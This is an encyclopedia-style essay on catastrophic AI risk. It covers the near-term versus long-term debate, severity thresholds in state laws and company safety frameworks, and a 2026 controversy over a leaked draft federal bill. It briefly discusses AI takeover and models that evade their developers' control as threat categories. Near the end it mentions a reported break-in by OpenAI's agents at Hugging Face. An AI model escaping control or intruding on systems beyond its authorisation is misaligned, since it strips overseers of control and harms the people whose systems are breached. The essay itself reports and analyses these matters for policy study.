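# Catastrophic AI risk as a category distinct from near-term and long-term harms

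## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean, and what they confuse

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm above some high threshold of severity, no matter when. People who use the term disagree about where the threshold lies. The term competes with an older way of sorting worries about AI by date, or seemingly by date. From the mid-2010s on, people who study AI's effects on society spoke of "near-term" issues, such as biased algorithms and lost privacy, and "long-term" issues, such as machines that humans can no longer control. They also spoke of two groups of researchers, one attached to each set of issues and often impatient with the other. It is hard to judge the newer term without knowing what went wrong with the older pair, and much of the trouble came from how people defined the two words.

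### Harm, hazard and risk

Product safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For example, a frayed cable is a hazard, and the electric shock it could cause is a harm. If the cable is in a locked cupboard, the risk is small because a shock is unlikely, even though it would be just as severe.

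The product-safety definition of harm is a little narrow for AI. If a hiring program rejects a woman's application because of her sex, she has lost neither health nor property, but writers on AI and society still count her as harmed. The definition of risk fits AI better, and it doesn't depend on when the harm would occur. A harm expected next year and one expected in 2060 are equal risks if they are equally probable and equally severe. Anyone who sorts risks by date is therefore adding a criterion to the definition and should justify it.

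### How two camps formed

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation, gives the fullest history of the division. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on. Baum was generalising, and admitted that some experts accept both claims.

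Futurism is older than presentism. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence, and other pioneers expected human-level machines soon. Those machines did not arrive, and the field entered a quieter period known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems, each built for a single kind of task. Speculation about thinking machines became somewhat disreputable, and some researchers avoided it for fear of losing their colleagues' respect. On Baum's account, presentism began as a professional habit among engineers, well before it was much concerned with people harmed by bad algorithms.

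Two developments in the 2010s turned this difference of taste into a dispute. First, deep learning, a method of training neural networks with many layers, began to work well enough for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. This gave presentists real applications to worry about and made the futurists sound less fanciful. Then in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than people, and several celebrities took up its warnings. Critics soon objected. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in The New York Times in 2016 that hand-wringing over an existential threat (human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover) distracted from the sexism and racism already built into working systems. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on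 Mars. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2016, Baum (2016) described one group that wanted action now against machines that might be centuries away, and another that dismissed the fear as speculative and premature.

Presentists such as Crawford pointed to the software that courts in the United States were using to rate criminal defendants. Its racial bias led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Another standard example was the data breach that resulted from a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London. The best-known futurist concern was Bostrom's, that an AI could take over the world and kill everyone. Other futurists wrote about how AI far more advanced than today's might change the balance of power between states.

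Baum argues that many futurists put AI that does not exist ahead of present harms such as racist sentencing because they start from ethics and only then arrive at AI. If every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. (This is close to what philosophers now call longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.) On that view, even a small chance of an AI that changes the whole course of history outweighs most present problems. Baum saw the irony that the principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong also leads futurists to look past it. Presentists start instead with the AI in front of them, which they can test, and then ask what it does to people.

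Several authors have tried to reconcile the two groups. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called the perceived gap between their issues a mistake. It argued that current policies and collaborations could shape outcomes decades later, so the long-term group had reason to care about the present, while the near-term group could use the long-term group's forecasting and contingency work. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two sides cooperate on particular policies without first settling their deeper differences. Their summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) went further, saying that the disagreements are real but do not fall neatly into a near-term camp and a long-term one.

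### The letter and the statement of 2023

Until 2023 this was mostly a quarrel among specialists. On 22 March that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They listed worries from both sides of the supposed divide between near-term and long-term harms: machines flooding our information channels with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of our civilisation. The letter's first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

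Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that 2021 paper, objected to the letter nine days later. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported the same charge from other critics, who said the letter neglected racist and sexist bias.

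Part of this complaint is mistaken. The letter's first question was about propaganda and untruth, and its demands included tools to tell real media from synthetic, which Gebru and colleagues had themselves proposed and still supported. But the letter did leave out the workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, the artists whose work companies had taken, and the migrants who meet automated border controls. Gebru and colleagues also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds" because it shifts blame from the companies to the software. These objections are about who counts as a victim and who should answer for the harm, not about when the harm happens.

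The second document was a single sentence, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence gives no timeframe for the risk. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), identifies the subject by severity, as "some of AI's most severe risks". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, asked governments to address both immediate risks such as misinformation and future threats to human existence.

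Commentators still took the statement for a long-term manifesto. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects their replies. The legal scholar Ryan Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality and eroding the integrity of information, and that attention belonged on things that "are actually happening". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement regulatory interference. Sætra and Danaher group the objections into five: the risks are speculative, the warnings divert attention from real harms, they are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, they get in the way of AI's benefits, and they feed hype. Only the objection about diverted attention mentions the short term, and Calo's version of it depends on whether a harm is certain rather than how soon it will happen. Whether one worry crowds out another is a separate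 and partly empirical question.

### Four dimensions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions in circulation and found that writers rarely used the two terms as opposite ends of one scale. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced. Under these definitions, a slow harm from present-day software that nobody will notice until 2050 is neither near-term nor long-term, while a problem could be both if AI advances very fast.

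Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the labels run together:

- *Capabilities*: whether a concern relates to the AI systems of today or to much more advanced ones. Hiring software belongs at one end and a machine that outwits every human at the other.
- *Impacts*: whether the consequences for society are immediate or lie much further in the future. This is about when the effects arrive, and it can come apart from how advanced the technology is.
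- *Certainty*: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- *Extremity*: whether to look at harms of every size or to give priority to those that are particularly large in scale.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum, and they are not independent of one another. Someone who wants to study the largest possible harms, for example, will usually have to accept some speculation. "Long-term" could literally refer to either capabilities or impacts. Certainty and extremity have nothing directly to do with time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing one problem over another. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on advanced AI, expressed a preference for extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply. Ng appealed to certainty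 in his quip about Mars, asking how anyone could worry productively about a place where nobody has set foot.

These motives reflect moral and empirical disagreements that the labels don't capture. The moral ones include whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, and whether the worst-off should come first. A researcher who puts the worst-off first will probably work on social justice whatever she thinks about superintelligence. The empirical ones are mainly about how fast AI will progress and whether anything done now could affect the outcome. Two people can therefore end up in the same "camp" for different reasons. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that a person might work on current systems out of concern for people alive today, because advanced AI seems too far off to predict, or because today's problems look as high-stakes as any future ones.

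Prunkl and Whittlestone also plotted capabilities against impacts and placed research groups on the chart. They put the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for present systems with immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford across the top, for work on the distant effects of AI at every level of capability. They put their own work in the upper left, which covers the lasting effects of systems that exist now or soon will, and thought that corner was neglected. Questions in that corner, such as whether unfair algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality or how data-hungry applications are changing what people expect of privacy, don't fit clearly under either "near-term" or "long-term".

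The best example of how these terms confuse an argument is a dispute between serious people. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tested Bostrom's alarm about superintelligence against expert opinion. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that a scholarly society for AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni took 25 years to be past the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

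The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument", and he thought experts' median dates tended to be too early. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger, but Bostrom had, and more than half of the leading researchers who answered his survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

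In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two futurists who advocated early research wrote that they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted to start at once because they thought the safety work would take several decades.

Etzioni's evidence was about capabilities, while Bostrom's claim was about extremity. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, they disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem in 2016. A distant arrival date does give Etzioni some support on tractability, because it is hard to do useful safety work on a machine that nobody can yet describe. But that argument needs evidence about what early research can achieve, which a poll about arrival dates does not provide.

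### Five cases

The problem is easier to see with specific harms. The scores below are rough, and a reasonable person might put several of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Capabilities needed | When the impacts fall | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Today's | Now | High | Low to moderate: many people, each with a limited loss | Near-term |
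| AI-aided release of a pathogen | Today's, or somewhat better | Could start any year | Low to medium | Very high | Unclear |
| Large cyberattack | Today's | Could start any day | High that AI helps attackers, medium that an attack is vast | Moderate to very high | Near-term, if any |
| Entrenched mass surveillance | Today's | From now on, for decades | High that it happens, medium that it becomes permanent | High | Near-term |
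| Takeover by a superhuman system | Beyond today's | Date disputed, effects permanent | Low | Highest | Long-term |

The labels fit the hiring tool well and the takeover tolerably, because people coined them with roughly those two cases in mind. But "long-term" describes the takeover's technology, uncertainty and lasting effects better than its date, on which experts disagree by decades.

AI help with biological weapons doesn't fit neatly under either "near-term" or "long-term". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, covers risks that are already materialising and others that are uncertain but could be severe, and this risk belongs partly to both groups. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts remain unsure how far AI raises the real-world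 danger, because making such weapons involves practical barriers that a chatbot cannot remove. But an attack would not require superintelligence. Calling the risk "long-term" makes it look like a problem for the next generation, while calling it "near-term" groups it with harms such as privacy breaches, without indicating that it could kill a great many people.

"Near-term" accurately describes when AI-enabled cyberattacks could happen, but not how severe they could be. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill, so these attacks are near-term in both technology and timing. The label applies whether an attack steals a customer database or causes a power grid to fail in winter.

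Stix and Maas give facial recognition as a typical near-term concern, and the technology is already in use. But the impacts of surveillance could be very long-term, since much of what people fear is that a government will build a system no later generation can dismantle. Critics can easily misunderstand each other when one calls surveillance "near-term" because the cameras already exist and another calls it "long-term" because the harm could be permanent.

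Whether two cases belong together depends on which column is used to compare them. The pathogen is grouped with the hiring tool if the comparison is by capabilities, but with the takeover if it is by extremity.

Sætra and Danaher took the second route and applied the risk matrix, a chart that companies use to rank dangers by likelihood and impact, to AI. They rated runaway AI that causes extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely high in likelihood but lower in impact. They stress that these ratings are tentative. The chart has no axis for time, and people can place both kinds of risk on it without first taking a side. Its two axes are also close to the definition of risk that engineers already use.

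It does not replace the four dimensions, because likelihood differs from certainty. Astronomers understand asteroid strikes well and think a large one is very unlikely in any given year, but people disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. Sætra and Danaher concede that critics who see talk of existential risk as cover for a sinister agenda are unlikely to fill in a matrix with the people they suspect of it.

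### The proposal for a medium term

Some researchers kept the two categories and added a third period between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended looking at how different sectors might change over 5 to 10 years. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, extended the window to 15 years. Its case for this middle period starts with the weaknesses of the other two. Near-term work tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias and data privacy, for example, became serious topics after public scandals, when the systems were already in use. Long-term work is so abstract that it gives little guidance on what to build or forbid today.

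The Collingridge dilemma is that nobody can predict a technology's effects before it matures, and by the time the effects are clear, it is often too late to change them. There may be a "sweet spot" somewhere between 5 and 15 years from now, where effects follow closely enough from current trends to prepare for but can still be changed. In one of the Cambridge examples, biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could combine to lock in far greater inequality. In another, machine learning inside water or power systems could create weak points where an accident would kill many people.

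Baum took up the idea in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), hypothesizing that there is an intermediate period that matters to both presentists and futurists. Autonomous weapons are a promising example. The AI of 2020 could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, but somewhat better AI might, so anyone who cares about armed conflict today has reason to follow that change. Baum also raised the objection that the intermediate period might be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too minor to interest futurists. Across topics ranging from corporate AI development to the military, Baum found some support for the hypothesis and some unclear cases.

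Baum found six ways to define the near term and the long term: by calendar date, or by how feasible, certain or capable the AI is, how large its impacts are, or how urgent it is. Baum defined the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability, knowing that this would blur the dates. For example, the American B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, is due to fly into the 2050s. If the air force fitted it with algorithms from 2020, it would still be carrying "near-term" AI thirty years later. Meanwhile, human-level AI, which is "long-term" by definition, might arrive within 25 years or much sooner.

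A medium-term category includes harms that build up over a decade, such as the surveillance system that gradually becomes impossible to remove, and it stops researchers from jumping straight from this year's scandal to the end of the world. But it doesn't sort harms by severity. Baum's working assumption was that impacts grow with time, from mildest for near-term AI to most extreme for long-term AI. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* lists reasons to doubt this, including that AI systems can have effects that outlast their own period. The pathogen is a clearer counterexample, since it needs little or nothing beyond today's AI and could be among the worst events on anyone's list. A window of 5 to 15 years would exclude its release next spring but include a mildly unfair hiring program ten years from now. The dates covered by such a window also change as time passes. When Prunkl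 and Whittlestone recommended looking 5 to 10 years ahead, they meant 2025 to 2030.

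## How severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic

Sorting harms by severity instead of by date only helps if people agree on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and so far they don't. Under California law, a risk can count as catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people. One of the largest funders of AI safety research asks instead about events that endanger billions.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

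Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined such risks as those that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale, and acknowledged that this was not a sharp definition. They considered an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage too small to qualify. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would qualify, even if it spared some part of the world. They did not specify where the threshold lies in the thousandfold range between these examples.

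The phrase is vague partly because it combines how far a harm spreads with how bad it is for the people it reaches. The Black Death may have killed a third of the people in Europe, or about a tenth of humanity, but it never reached the Americas. The influenza of 1918 killed a smaller share of humanity, perhaps 3% to 6%, but was more clearly global because it reached almost everywhere.

Existential risk covers extinction and other disasters that allow no recovery, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny. A 2002 paper by Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

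The grid shows why most writers treat existential risk as a subset of global catastrophic risk. Anything that ends humanity's prospects does serious damage worldwide, but the world can also suffer serious damage and recover, as it did after 1918. A possible exception is a world government that takes power without bloodshed, keeps everybody fed and permanently rules out any other kind of future. Many philosophers would call that an existential catastrophe because of what humanity has lost for good. But since it causes no deaths or illnesses, it is a global catastrophe only if lost possibilities count as damage to wellbeing.

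Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* also treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, and gives a working test for the wider category. When staff consider a grant in the global catastrophic risks portfolio (formerly called "Longtermism"), they often ask how much it reduces the chance of "a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people". This test is precise enough for comparing grants, since staff don't have to decide whether an event that endangers 900 million people qualifies. A company must be able to tell whether it has to file a report, so legislators have written much more precise definitions with far lower thresholds.

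### The 50-person line in American law

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, contains the definition that most later American texts follow. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Property can be intangible, so damage need not be physical to meet the billion-dollar threshold.

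The numbers are only part of the definition. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
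- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

A harm must meet all these conditions, so an enormous one can still fall outside the definition. Suppose that over two years a chatbot persuades lonely users, in separate conversations, to stop taking their heart medicine, and 3,000 of them die. That is 60 times the casualty threshold, but the deaths did not come from a single incident, the model did not make a weapon or escape anyone's control, and bad advice is not obviously murder or assault.

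Meeting California's definition has fairly mild consequences, because it determines what companies must study and disclose but does not give officials the power to stop a model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments when they release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

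SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on when the harm will happen. A nerve-gas attack planned with a frontier model would count even if it happened next week. The law firm Goodwin (2025) told clients that the law deals with catastrophic risk and not with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", but "more immediate" comes from the older near-term vocabulary and doesn't fit the law.

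New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, with a definition that matches California's, including the three exclusions. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillSponsor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

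Earlier versions of the California and New York bills set the threshold higher than 50. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 put it at more than 100 people, and the Assembly first described a bill with the lower figure in September 2025. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars. According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation for businesses, that version would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they found it created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended act has a lower threshold but is mostly about disclosure and reporting. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also sets its threshold at 100.

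*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the American bills it covered set the threshold between 50 and 100 deaths, with a financial threshold of $1 billion. The European Union's rules differ mainly in that they also cover societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which are hard to measure in deaths.

Federal proposals use much the same definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, largely keeps the states' wording, and ArcaMax gives its thresholds as more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars. In the same month Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a policy proposal recommending a definition in line with SB 53. It then turned the proposal into a draft federal bill and circulated it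 among congressional offices. The definition in that draft, as quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), matches California's almost word for word.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies also decide which harms are severe enough to require special safeguards, and they have tended to set higher numbers than the legislators. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 and rewritten several times since, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also uses the phrase "severe harm", but it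 sets thresholds by a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, rather than by casualties.

| Text | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | Over $1 billion in property | Single incident, and one of three kinds of conduct by the model |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | The same, with "more than fifty people" | Over $1 billion in property | Same as California |
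| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | The same, with "more than 50 people" | Over $1 billion in property | Same as California |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, as quoted by Novara Media | The same, with "more than 50 people" | Over $1 billion in property | Single incident; the risk must also be imminent before the government can block a model |
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A model must directly cause the harm |
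| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm must come from a tracked capability |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | No number | No number | Levels of capability |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10,000 deaths too few, 10 million enough | $10 billion too little, $10 trillion enough | Global in scope |
| Open Philanthropy | "endangers billions of people" | None | None |

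The largest threshold in the table, Open Philanthropy's "billions", is at least 20 million times the smallest, which is 50 people. This ratio takes "billions" to mean one billion, or about one in eight people alive.

If "thousands" means 2,000, the companies' figure is 40 times the legal one. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker of 10 million deaths is 5,000 times the companies' figure, and a billion is 100 times larger again. Multiplied together, these steps give the 20 million-fold gap. But the figures measure different things. The state laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, Bostrom and Ćirković count only deaths, and Open Philanthropy counts people in danger, most of whom might survive. If they all counted only deaths, the gap would probably shrink but would still span several orders of magnitude.

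The thresholds also imply how much financial damage is equivalent to one casualty. The state laws set thresholds of a billion dollars or 50 people, which is 20 million dollars per casualty. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker implies one million dollars per death, and the companies' figures imply about 100 million. These ratios affect which disasters qualify, though nobody proposed them as prices. Under the state laws, a cyberattack that destroys 1.1 billion dollars of property and hurts nobody qualifies as catastrophic, just as one that kills 51 hospital patients does.

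### Four hard cases

If AI caused a bank to lose 500 million dollars, the loss would be too small to count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which sets its monetary threshold at 1 billion dollars. It would have just met the threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ordinary software has already caused a loss of nearly that size. In August 2012 a faulty trading program cost the American firm Knight Capital about 440 million dollars in under an hour, which nearly destroyed the firm but only briefly disrupted Wall Street.

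If the loss were 5 billion dollars, ten times the original, whether it counted as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 would depend on the definition's other conditions. It would count if an AI agent working without supervision had stolen the money. If the bank's own traders had lost it by following a model's bad advice, the definition would not apply, because that is not theft, a cyberattack or an escape.

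The Bhopal gas leak is harder to classify. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. It killed thousands of people within days and injured more than half a million, and some estimates of the eventual death toll reach 15,000 or more. Most people would call it a catastrophe. It far exceeds the 50-person threshold and meets the "thousands" in the companies' frameworks. But it is near the bottom of the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left undecided, and it happened in one city. A threshold set only in dollars could have missed it, since Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million.

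If a frontier model had been running the Bhopal plant and had released the gas by mistake, the death toll would have been the same, and it would clearly have been a single incident. But an industrial accident is not the release of a chemical weapon, and California's law lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, but not manslaughter or negligence. If the model was doing its job badly and not evading anyone's control, one could fairly argue that the risk of such an accident is not a "catastrophic risk" under that law. A court might still decide that it is, for example by treating extreme recklessness as murder. Even so, it is odd that a definition of catastrophe leaves doubt about whether it covers one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

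COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, because both its death toll and its economic damage exceeded their upper marker. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in two ordinary years. The International Monetary Fund put the lost economic output at more than 12 trillion dollars. The pandemic was not an existential catastrophe, since it killed about 0.2% of the world's population and societies recovered.

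Whether COVID-19 passes Open Philanthropy's test depends on the meaning of "endangers". The virus infected or threatened billions of people, but the danger to most of them was small. It passes if any real chance of death counts as danger, but not if the word implies something like a nuclear war. Under American law, the result would depend on how the virus began. If someone had used a frontier model's expert-level help to build and release it as a weapon, it would count, and all the deaths would plausibly arise from a single incident even though they took years. If it had escaped from a laboratory where scientists were using the same model to design vaccines, the case would resemble Bhopal because there would be no weapon.

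The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the most difficult of the four cases because its harm was large only in total and can't be traced to a single day. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. For part of that time, officials used a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Families lost their homes, marriages broke up, and the authorities took some children into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

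The scandal's financial harm could come close to the American threshold. If the average demand was 40,000 euros, 26,000 demands would total 1.04 billion euros. But the scandal meets almost none of the conditions in SB 53, because the harm arose from thousands of separate decisions, officials were nominally in charge, and the software was a simple scoring system that used far less computing power than a frontier model. The EU's AI Act fits the scandal better. Under the Act, a "serious incident" can be the death of one person or a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims.

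It seems reasonable to call a single scandal in one country a grave injustice but not a catastrophe, because a category that includes everything terrible is useless. That reasoning is less convincing if the same kind of system operates in 50 countries for 20 years. Some researchers argue that such harms can add up to a catastrophe without any one dramatic event.

### The reaction in October 2026

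Three states had put the 50-person line into law with little public notice. It drew attention after Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported the figures plainly, but other outlets used them to criticize the proposal. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage were apparently no problem. Truthdig made a similar criticism in its headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026).

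The mockery came from the right as well as the left. In *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, an article for the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) asked how many casualties it takes to make AI a catastrophic threat and gave Anthropic's answer as more than 50. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cited critics who thought the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and "monetise human life". By 20 October, Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Anthropic was on the defensive despite its reputation for promoting safety.

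Some of this was unfair. The draft's threshold applies to a forecast, so the government can go to court before anybody dies, and "free kills" is wrong. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) mentioned only killing in its headline, although serious injuries count too. But TechSpot's joke reflects a real limit. The government could not use this power to block a model if the evidence showed that it was likely to kill 49 people.

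Whether the government could use some other power is disputed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the bill would not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls, and that companies would remain liable for harm below the threshold. Liability is important, but it mostly takes effect after people have been hurt.

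Specialists in AI policy cared less about the number than about the conditions attached to it. Stanciuc reports that the risk must be both foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in a federal court. Hashim adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

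The word "imminent" also makes timing a criterion again, which a definition by severity was supposed to avoid. A model that will probably help somebody kill 10,000 people three years from now is a catastrophic risk under the draft's definition, but it may not be an imminent one, in which case the court could not block the model.

Cimino defended the threshold as language taken directly from California law, but allowed that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The language does come from California law, but there the 50-person line determines what a company must write about, while the draft uses it to limit what the government may do. A critic can accept that a company need not publish an assessment of a risk to 40 people and still object when officials cannot act on that risk. This may explain why the same figure drew little objection in June, when it appeared in the Great American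 AI Act. The criticism of that bill reported by ArcaMax was about overriding state laws, not the number.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, described the thresholds as a compromise from the start between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Opponents of lower thresholds could once describe nightmare scenarios about what might count. By October, Mowshowitz argued, the balance of power had shifted and there were real examples to work from, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

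### The case for a low trigger

There are good reasons to set a legal trigger for catastrophic harm well below what the word "catastrophic" suggests. Fifty casualties is a low figure by that standard. A hotel fire or a coach crash can kill that many people, and few would call either a threat to civilisation.

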